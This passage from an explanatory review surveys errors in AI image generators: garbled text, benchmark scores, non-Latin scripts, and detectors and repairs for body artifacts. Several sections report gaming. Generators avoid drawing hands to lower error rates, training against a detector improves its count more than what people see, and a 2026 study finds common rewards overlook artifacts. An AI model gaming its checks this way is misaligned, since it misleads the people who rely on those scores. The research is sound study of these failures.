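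Developers can also improve the training pictures. Rare words and characters seldom appear in photographs, but software can print any number of them onto backgrounds, with captions that are certain to match. Developers can also make the captions of existing pictures more detailed. In a sample of 100 pictures from the collection that Liu and colleagues used, about 71 contained text, and about 60% showed some match between the caption and that text. When a caption leaves out the words on a sign, the generator is trained to draw letters without learning which prompt they belong to. This would encourage meaningless background text, which captions that transcribe every sign should reduce. Both remedies are plausible, but their separate effects are hard to measure in finished generators because developers usually change the data and the model together.

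A language model can help as the text encoder, where it may bring the spelling knowledge that PaLM had. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 use language models that can also process pictures for this. A separate language model can also rewrite the prompt, for example by writing out a newspaper's headlines, so that the image generator doesn't have to invent them. *GenOlympiad* measured rewriting on a wide range of difficult prompts, not only those about text. Rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT Image 2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, while PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built for the purpose, made almost no difference.

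### Rewards from text recognition

Ordinary training treats a wrong letter as a few wrong pixels. To make spelling count for more, developers can continue training with a reward for accurate text. The generator draws several pictures for one prompt, OCR reads the text in each, and training makes the more accurate pictures more likely. A typical reward is 1 − (number of edits needed to correct the text ÷ length of the correct text). "Stoping" in place of "Stopping" would score 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

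Checking generated text with OCR works better for English than for Chinese. A wrong English letter usually changes what the OCR reads, but a Chinese character with an extra stroke still reads as the intended one. *TextVerifier* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one OCR program read a clearly malformed character with over 99% confidence. Developers train OCR software to ignore differences in font, blur and shape, so it can treat a malformed character as another variation.

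The researchers therefore built a checker that compares each character with a description of its parts. The character 好, for example, has 女 on the left and 子 on the right. They trained the checker partly on pairs of pictures from an unfinished text-drawing model. In each pair, an early attempt at a character was the worse example and a later attempt was the better one.

They then used different rewards to train Qwen-Image further:

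| Reward | Characters drawn correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| OCR only | 82.2% |
| OCR and the new checker | 91.5% |
| TextPecker, an older and larger checker | 91.9% |

The new checker also produced these percentages, so the model trained with it had an advantage. The result for TextPecker is more convincing, because that model improved by almost 11 points on a test not used in its training. A reward that depends on the shape of characters evidently helps. Both checkers made the pictures less varied and slightly lowered their attractiveness score.

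*GlyphPrinter* (2026) instead uses preference training with human judgements about separate regions of text, so a person can mark one bad character without rejecting the whole picture.

### Scores for the models of 2026

Older text benchmarks have become too easy for the leading models. On LongText-Bench, *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports scores of 0.019 in English and 0.006 in Chinese for Janus Pro, a model from early 2025. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports 0.960 and 0.961 for GPT Image 2 and calls the benchmark largely saturated, with most top models between 0.96 and 0.99. In November 2026, *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* reported that SenseNova-U1.5 outscored Nvidia's own system, with 98.80 out of 100 on LongText-Bench and 94.80 on CVTG-2K, whose prompts ask for two to five pieces of text. Nvidia's system scored 97.98 and 92.53 with help from GPT-6.

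*UltraText Bench* is harder, with 432 prompts describing scenes such as menus, receipts, newspapers and web pages, each with four to twelve separate pieces of text. The required text averages 490 characters for the lightest English prompts and 2,387 for the heaviest, compared with 395 and 744 for the Chinese prompts. A vision-language model rates each picture from 0 to 100, mainly on whether the text is correct and complete (60%) and how clear it is (30%).

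| Model | English, lightest | English, heaviest | Chinese, lightest | Chinese, heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, low quality | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.6 | 90.8 |
| GPT Image 1.5, high quality | 97.3 | 77.2 | 39.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT Image 1, high quality | 75.8 | 37.9 | 30.5 | 9.1 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1 Base | 84.2 | 57.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 |
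| Qwen-Image-2512 | 86.5 | 42.9 | 89.5 | 49.9 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 86.8 | 35.7 | 33.3 | 11.8 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 24.9 | 18.6 | 12.2 | 13.9 |

OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 failed at dense Chinese text, but GPT Image 2, released four months later, earned near-perfect ratings. All the open models, even the best, Boogu-Image, still lose points on the prompts with the longest text. Those prompts also contain more separate pieces of text, so the benchmark can't show how much of the decline comes from length alone.

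Clear letters can still spell the wrong words. FLUX.1 dev averaged 49 for clarity but only 0.9 for correct and complete text. Versions that use fewer generation steps had the same problem. Z-Image-Turbo, for example, scored almost 4 points higher than the standard Z-Image for clarity but nearly 15 points lower for correctness, although the two also differed in other settings.

GPT Image 2's near-perfect ratings are hard to reconcile with the 28% word error rate that Hong and Zhou measured. OCR mistakes and the odd spacing in WikiText may explain part of the difference. The benchmark's judge also sometimes rates images too highly. It gave full marks to a picture of computer code in which some of the small characters were visibly degraded. Ten people helped check the ratings, but the paper gives no figures for how well they agreed with the judge. GPT Image 2 is clearly much better than its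 predecessors, but a rating of 99 doesn't mean 99% of the characters are correct.

Few benchmarks score small text separately. *VTR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text in generated videos, collected descriptions of what made text unreadable, and the most frequent words were "small" and "blurry". This pattern agrees with the tests of autoencoders, though video models may have more trouble with detail than image models do.

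### Chinese, Arabic and rarer scripts

Spelling is harder for text encoders in some languages than in English. Liu and colleagues found that the largest multilingual T5 spelled 60% of Thai words correctly and the largest PaLM 63%, while ByT5 spelled 99% correctly.

Chinese has far more symbols to learn than an alphabet does. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes ChineseWord, a test in which an image generator must draw each of 8,105 characters in its own picture. One group of developers replaced the test's AI judge with optical character recognition (OCR) because vision-language models failed on rare characters.

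Such general-purpose judges also miss malformed characters, so a high score from one is weak evidence that every stroke is right. Chen and colleagues had people check 7,358 Chinese characters in generated pictures, and 642 were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol found 37 of the wrong characters. Gemini 3.7 Flash found 347 but also flagged 1,122 correct ones. The specialised checker found 551 and flagged 113 correct ones.

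Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reports that OpenAI said GPT Image 2 brought "significant gains" in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. The Chinese results above support part of this claim.

*MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) tests how well 12 systems change the text in existing pictures in 12 languages. Every system did worse in some languages than in others, with the largest losses in Hebrew and Arabic and the smallest in Dutch and Spanish. The errors included missing accents, letters from different scripts in one word, and text in reversed order. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so a generator can draw every letter well and still produce an unreadable word by reversing their order. The systems usually preserved the layout and background, so people who can't read the language can easily miss these mistakes.

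Errors in rarer scripts are hard even to measure. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested text-reading software on more than 100 scripts. Most models read fewer than ten well, and even the best couldn't handle more than thirty. Given an unfamiliar script, they sometimes returned characters from a similar one they could read. Developers can't use such software to score image generators, or to reward them for correct spelling, in scripts it reads poorly.

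### Legible writing with faulty steps

A page can also be clear and correctly spelled but say something wrong. Hong and Zhou tested this in June 2026 by asking image generators to solve problems and write out their working inside the picture. The tasks included 500 competition-style mathematics problems and 400 school science questions. GPT-5.2 read the pictures and judged the final answer and each step separately. For comparison, GPT-5.2 also solved the same problems in ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average percentage of valid steps.

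| Model | Mathematics: answers | Mathematics: steps | Science: answers | Science: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text only | 93.4 | 96.9 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| GPT Image 2 | 72.8 | 84.5 | 96.5 | 93.1 |
| GPT Image 1.5, medium quality | 52.0 | 61.5 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.8 | 50.7 | 94.0 | 71.0 |
| Nano Banana | 76.1 | 41.9 | 98.1 | 31.9 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 60.8 | 37.6 | 97.5 | 86.1 |

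Nano Banana answered 98% of the science questions correctly, but only about a third of the steps beside those answers were valid. Some generators repeated earlier steps or inserted ones that didn't follow from anything before them. Poor lettering can't explain most of these errors, since another AI model rated 99.6% of the characters in Nano Banana's mathematics pictures as clear, and its ratings broadly agreed with human ones.

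The answer scores may be too high, because a language model can silently correct a garbled answer as it reads. The step scores also depend on GPT-5.2's judgement, and it may give higher scores to solutions set out the way it would write them. But the gap between Nano Banana's answers and its steps is too large for small scoring errors to explain. A generated picture of a worked solution may show the correct result without a valid argument for it.

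## Finding and repairing errors

Developers can discard flawed pictures, redraw them, or train a generator to make fewer of them. They can't inspect thousands of pictures by hand, so they need software to find the errors first, and the software's mistakes carry over into the repair.

### ArtifactLens: better questions for an existing model

*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for errors in pictures of human bodies. It reports only whether a picture contains an artifact. Most earlier detectors were networks that researchers had trained on 30,000 to 300,000 labelled pictures. ArtifactLens instead uses an existing vision-language model, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training a network. It uses labelled pictures only to improve the questions it gives the model.

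ArtifactLens has a separate "specialist" for each kind of error, such as a deformed hand, a deformed face or a missing leg. To catch a hand with six fingers, for example, an object detector first finds every hand and crops the picture around it, leaving a wide margin. A vision-language model then receives both the crop and the whole picture and answers yes or no to whether the hand is deformed. ArtifactLens flags the picture if any specialist answers yes for any crop.

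Each question comes with ten labelled example pictures that resemble the one being tested. They are grouped in pairs that look alike, except that only one picture in each pair has the artifact. The question also includes a written instruction. A language model drafts many versions of this instruction, and the system keeps those that work best on labelled pictures.

Two numbers describe how well a detector does. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really have an artifact, and recall is the share of flawed pictures that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

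F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 2.5 Pro detected artifacts with a precision of 0.82 but a recall of only 0.44 when it was asked one plain question per picture. Inside ArtifactLens, its precision was 0.76 and its recall 0.91, which raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.82. GPT-4o's recall rose even more, from 0.14 to 0.87. Burgess and colleagues conclude that these models could already recognise artifacts and only needed better prompting.

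Part of the problem was excessive caution. When a language model drafted the instructions freely, 96% of them said to flag only clear errors, and none said to flag doubtful ones. In a simpler version of the system, requiring the instructions to vary in strictness raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.78. Excessive caution may also explain why the AI judges in earlier tests missed so many small defects.

### A high score for flagging nearly everything

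The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the test pictures contain an artifact. The pictures come from five collections, the largest of which is *MagicMirror* by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025). The last column of the table shows the F1 score of a detector that flags every picture, calculated from the artifact rate.

| Collection | Generators | Pictures with an artifact | ArtifactLens, F1 | Flagging everything, F1 |
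|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynArtifact | Early Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3 | 65.4% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| AbHuman | SDXL | 70.2% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Human Artifact Dataset | DALL·E 2 and 3, SDXL, Midjourney | 70.6% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| AIGC Human-Aware-1K | Pika | 65.4% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| MagicMirror | FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, Kolors, Midjourney 6.1 | 66.6% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

On average, 76% of the pictures that ArtifactLens flags have artifacts, compared with 68% of all the pictures tested, so it does better than flagging every picture. But these averages imply that it wrongly flags about 60% of the pictures without artifacts. That may be acceptable to someone who can easily generate more pictures, but it makes ArtifactLens a poor tool for comparing two good generators.

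The system needs few labels. The main results use up to 5,000 labelled pictures per collection, and cutting this to 400 lowered the average F1 from 0.82 to 0.74. Asking one combined question instead of using specialists lowers F1 by about 0.05 but takes many fewer calls to the model.

Burgess and colleagues don't report separate scores for hands, faces and feet, and the overall scores mostly reflect hands. In AbHuman, for example, 63% of the pictures have a hand error, compared with 8% each for feet and heads, so a detector could miss most bad feet and still score well. Outside human anatomy, the best F1 score was 0.68 for animals, 0.53 for objects that interact impossibly and 0.40 for misshapen objects.

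Some of the misses are matters of opinion. Ten people checked 600 pictures for hand errors, and their majority verdict had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.62 against the original labels. Its F1 of 0.70 was slightly below that of the best versions of ArtifactLens. The ten split evenly over hands that were small, blurred, partly hidden or drawn in an artistic style.

The collections also define errors differently. AIGC Human-Aware-1K has labels for missing and extra body parts but none for deformed ones, so its annotators sometimes marked a badly deformed hand as missing. This may help explain why a detector trained on the Human Artifact Dataset scored 0.87 on that dataset but only 0.61 on AIGC Human-Aware-1K.

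### MagicMirror and the hand shortcut

For *MagicMirror*, people labelled 343,269 pictures made from 50,000 prompts. They found artifacts in 37% of the pictures from FLUX.1 dev, 42% from Midjourney and 60% from Stable Diffusion 3. Errors in human bodies were the most common, followed by objects that merged or overlapped wrongly.

Wang and colleagues used these labels to train a detector called MagicAssessor. For human anatomy, it reached a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.62. For misshapen objects, the figures were only 0.34 and 0.36, partly because "objects" covers everything from chairs to the mirrors on a car.

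Generators draw hands badly so often that a detector can do well in training by treating every hand as an error. To prevent this, the researchers added extra pictures of correct hands and balanced the types of picture in each training batch. Without the balancing, the detector flagged nearly every picture. Its recall rose to 0.97, but its precision fell to 0.53 in a collection where about half the pictures are flawed. Its F1 score hardly changed, at 0.69 without balancing and 0.70 with it.

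Image generators can lower their error rates by avoiding difficult subjects, without drawing any better. When researchers tested 14 models on 800 new prompts, some models hid the hands or left out the main subject. The researchers then told the models to show the subject and added an automatic check that it was there. Even so, FLUX.1 dev scored 62 out of 100 and the newer Seedream 3.0 scored 60, which the researchers attribute to FLUX's tendency to produce stable, common poses.

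### HandRefiner: a new hand from a 3D model

*HandRefiner* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate program that fixes badly drawn hands in Stable Diffusion and SDXL images after the images are generated. The program first locates each hand, and a second network then fits a three-dimensional hand model to it. Because this network was trained only on normal hands, it nearly always produces a palm with five fingers, even if the picture shows seven.

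The program converts the 3D hand into a depth map, which records how far away each part is. It then blanks out the old hand, and Stable Diffusion draws a new one to fit the depth map. An added network called ControlNet feeds the map into the denoiser. At nearly every denoising step, the program restores the original picture outside the hand, so the face and background stay the same. Unlike the face repair described earlier, this method doesn't depend on enlarging the region.

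Fifty people compared 100 original pictures with their repaired versions and voted for the original, the repaired version or neither. The repaired version won more than half the votes for 70 pictures and the most votes for 84. The depth map had a palm and five fingers in 97 cases, so the fitted hand was rarely the cause of failure.

The repair could make skin look artificial. The researchers had trained ControlNet on computer-rendered hands with few wrinkles, and when the depth map had full control, the new hands were smooth too. With the depth map at about half strength, the hands kept the right shape and had a more natural texture. The method also struggled with intertwined fingers, and the researchers left out very small hands. According to *3D Hand Mesh-Guided AI-Generated Malformed Hand Refinement with Hand Pose Transformation* (2025), *HandRefiner*'s depth maps also lack the detail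 to guide the drawing of the palm or the back of the hand, so the newer method gives the generator the 3D hand directly.

*HandRefiner* left Stable Diffusion's own weights unchanged, so the denoiser could evidently draw good fingers once it was given their number and position. This fits both main explanations for extra fingers, locality and mode interpolation, because either could leave the denoiser without a reliable count. But with a standard ControlNet, which had been trained on depth maps of whole scenes, some of the new hands still had extra fingers. The repair needed training on hands as well as the right shape, so it can't isolate one cause.

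### GenShield: detection and correction in one model

*HandRefiner* works only on hands, and only where its detector finds one. In *GenShield*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to find and correct many kinds of error. They started from BAGEL, an open model that can interpret and draw pictures. GenShield describes what looks wrong, draws a corrected version of the whole picture, and then checks the result. It stops when it finds no artifacts. About 80% of the test pictures took two rounds, and 0.3% took six.

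To make training examples, the researchers took flawed pictures with written notes on their errors and had Google's Nano Banana Pro correct them. Twenty annotators then removed bad corrections, which left more than 10,000 pairs of flawed and corrected pictures. They checked whether the error remained and whether the model had added unnatural patterns, changed a person's identity, smoothed away detail, broken a correct shape or left a visible seam.

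GPT-5.2 and 20 volunteers judged whether the repaired pictures still had flaws in structure, physics or texture. The volunteers rated 50 pictures per method. The table gives the average rate over the three kinds of flaw.

| Method | Flaws according to GPT-5.2 | Flaws according to people |
|---|---|---|
| GenShield, several rounds | 15% | 16% |
| GenShield, one round | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-Image | 24% | 23% |
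| Nano Banana Pro | 24% | 25% |
| LEGION (an error locator) with redrawing by SDXL | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 53% | 41% |
| BAGEL without GenShield's training | 74% | 74% |

These averages understate how many pictures remain flawed. People found structural errors in 15% of GenShield's repaired pictures, physical errors in 12% and distorted textures in 19%. Between 19% and 46% of the pictures therefore had at least one of these flaws, depending on how often the flaws occurred together.

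The figures also don't measure whether the repair preserved the original content. Xu and colleagues report three automatic quality scores, but these compare each result with the phrase "A picture taken by a camera," so a repair that replaced one woman with another could still score well. GenShield has trouble with large areas of garbled text and severely distorted scenes.

GenShield has a flaw rate of 15% and BAGEL 74%, although they share the same basic architecture and autoencoder. Training on corrected pictures made most of the difference, so the errors aren't inevitable with this architecture. However, BAGEL may have done poorly partly because it had trouble following the request to repair a picture. Correcting a mostly sensible picture is also easier than drawing one from noise, so the comparison is weaker evidence of why the original generators made the errors.

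### DiffDoctor: training a generator against a detector

Repairing finished pictures doesn't stop the generator from making the same errors again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffDoctor*, use a detector to retrain the generator itself. Their detector gives every pixel p a confidence C(p), from 0 to 1, that it belongs to an artifact. The generator draws a picture from a prompt, the detector marks it, and training reduces the average confidence over the suspicious pixels:

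loss = (1/N) · Σ C(p), over the N pixels where C(p) is above 0.1

The detector is also a neural network, so the training software can calculate how a small change to the generator would change these marks. The method needs 3,000 prompts but no new pictures. It also gives small features more weight, because the calculation excludes large areas, such as the sky, where the detector finds nothing wrong.

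The researchers measured the results with the same detector and also showed 24 people pairs of pictures from before and after retraining, asking which was better in terms of artifacts. We can compare the two results by assuming that people always choose a flawless picture over a flawed one and otherwise pick at random. A fall of 61 percentage points in the share of flawed pictures would then lead them to choose the retrained version about 80% of the time.

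| Generator | Flawed before, by detector | Flawed after, by detector | Expected choice of retrained version | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 82.7% | 22.0% | 80% | 64% |
| SDXL | 55.3% | 27.5% | 64% | 68% |
| Kolors | 65.3% | 29.3% | 68% | 61% |

The calculation is rough, because people can also prefer the less flawed of two bad pictures. Still, viewers noticed a much smaller improvement in FLUX.1 than you would expect from the detector's count. Some of the changes probably improved the count without removing anything that bothered people. When judging general quality, viewers chose the old and new versions about equally often.

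Two other results give reason to distrust the detector's counts. It found more flawed pictures from FLUX.1 schnell than from SDXL, although SDXL had the higher error rate in most of the earlier tests that included a FLUX.1 model. When Burgess and colleagues tried the same detector on their five collections, it caught only 43% of the flawed pictures.

An early version of the detector had learned the same kind of shortcut as in *MagicMirror* and flagged almost every face and limb. Training therefore penalized nearly every picture of a person, however good, and pushed FLUX.1 into producing blurs. Even with the best detector, too much training led to overly smooth patterns. Stopping early prevented this, and mixing in ordinary training on real photographs delayed it.

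### Rewards that overlook artifacts

Training a generator to make pictures people like doesn't reliably remove artifacts. *DiffDoctor* tried this with HPSv2, a model of human preferences. According to its artifact detector, the share of flawed pictures hardly changed for FLUX.1 and Kolors, and rose from 55% to 81% for SDXL. The detector is unreliable, but other evidence supports this. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used rewards for beauty, human preference and matching the prompt all failed to penalise structural artifacts. It proposes adding another reward, ArtifactReward, which uses a few labelled examples to find a prompt that detects such errors.

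An artifact reward, like a text-recognition reward, can improve only what its detector recognises. The *DiffDoctor* detector doesn't cover errors that take reasoning to find, such as an object floating without support, so training with it doesn't teach the generator to avoid them.

*DiffDoctor* attributes artifacts to flawed training pictures and the generator's limited capacity. Its results are some evidence against capacity as the main cause. Adding and training only a small set of weights reduced the artifacts viewers saw in pictures from all three generators. The layouts barely changed, so the generators don't seem to have improved simply by hiding hands. These results make the ordinary training objective a more likely cause, because it penalizes small errors so little.

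But a remedy doesn't have to reverse the cause of a problem. Glasses correct short sight, although a lack of glasses doesn't cause it. The intrinsic-dimension correction described earlier also reduced the number of faulty hands without changing the training objective.

### When generated pictures become training data

As generated pictures become more common on the web, developers who collect training data there may also collect the artifacts in them. Aithal and colleagues tested an extreme case by training each new diffusion model only on the output of the previous one. Their first model, which drew simple shapes, wrongly repeated a shape in about 5% of its images. This share grew roughly exponentially over later generations, because each model learned its predecessor's mistakes and added more. In a similar experiment with 25 separate clusters of numbers, the clusters had nearly merged into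 one by the twentieth generation.

The researchers' filter for unstable samples slowed the decline. It worked better than discarding samples at random, both for the shapes and clusters and for pictures of handwritten digits.

A filter for large generators would have to be quite accurate. If a developer used ArtifactLens to filter pictures like those in its five test collections, about a third of the pictures that passed would still have an artifact, compared with 68% before filtering. ArtifactLens would also discard more than half of the pictures without artifacts.

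Real training sets are less extreme because they also contain photographs. Aithal and colleagues cite research in which models avoided collapse when each generation kept the real data and added newly generated pictures to it. *BlendFusion* (Venkatesh and Velury, 2026) likewise reports that errors build up unless developers add enough new real data. The experiments with small models therefore show that artifacts can spread through training data, but not how much this has affected any commercial generator.

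Some developers deliberately train models on generated pictures. GenShield was trained on pictures corrected by Nano Banana Pro, and Xu and colleagues warn that it may have inherited that model's faults, even though people had checked the pictures.

*BlendFusion* renders 3D scenes with graphics software instead of using AI-generated pictures. Venkatesh and Velury rendered 51,264 pictures from eight scenes, but only 11,224 passed their filters. The rest had faults such as being too dark or showing nothing recognisable.
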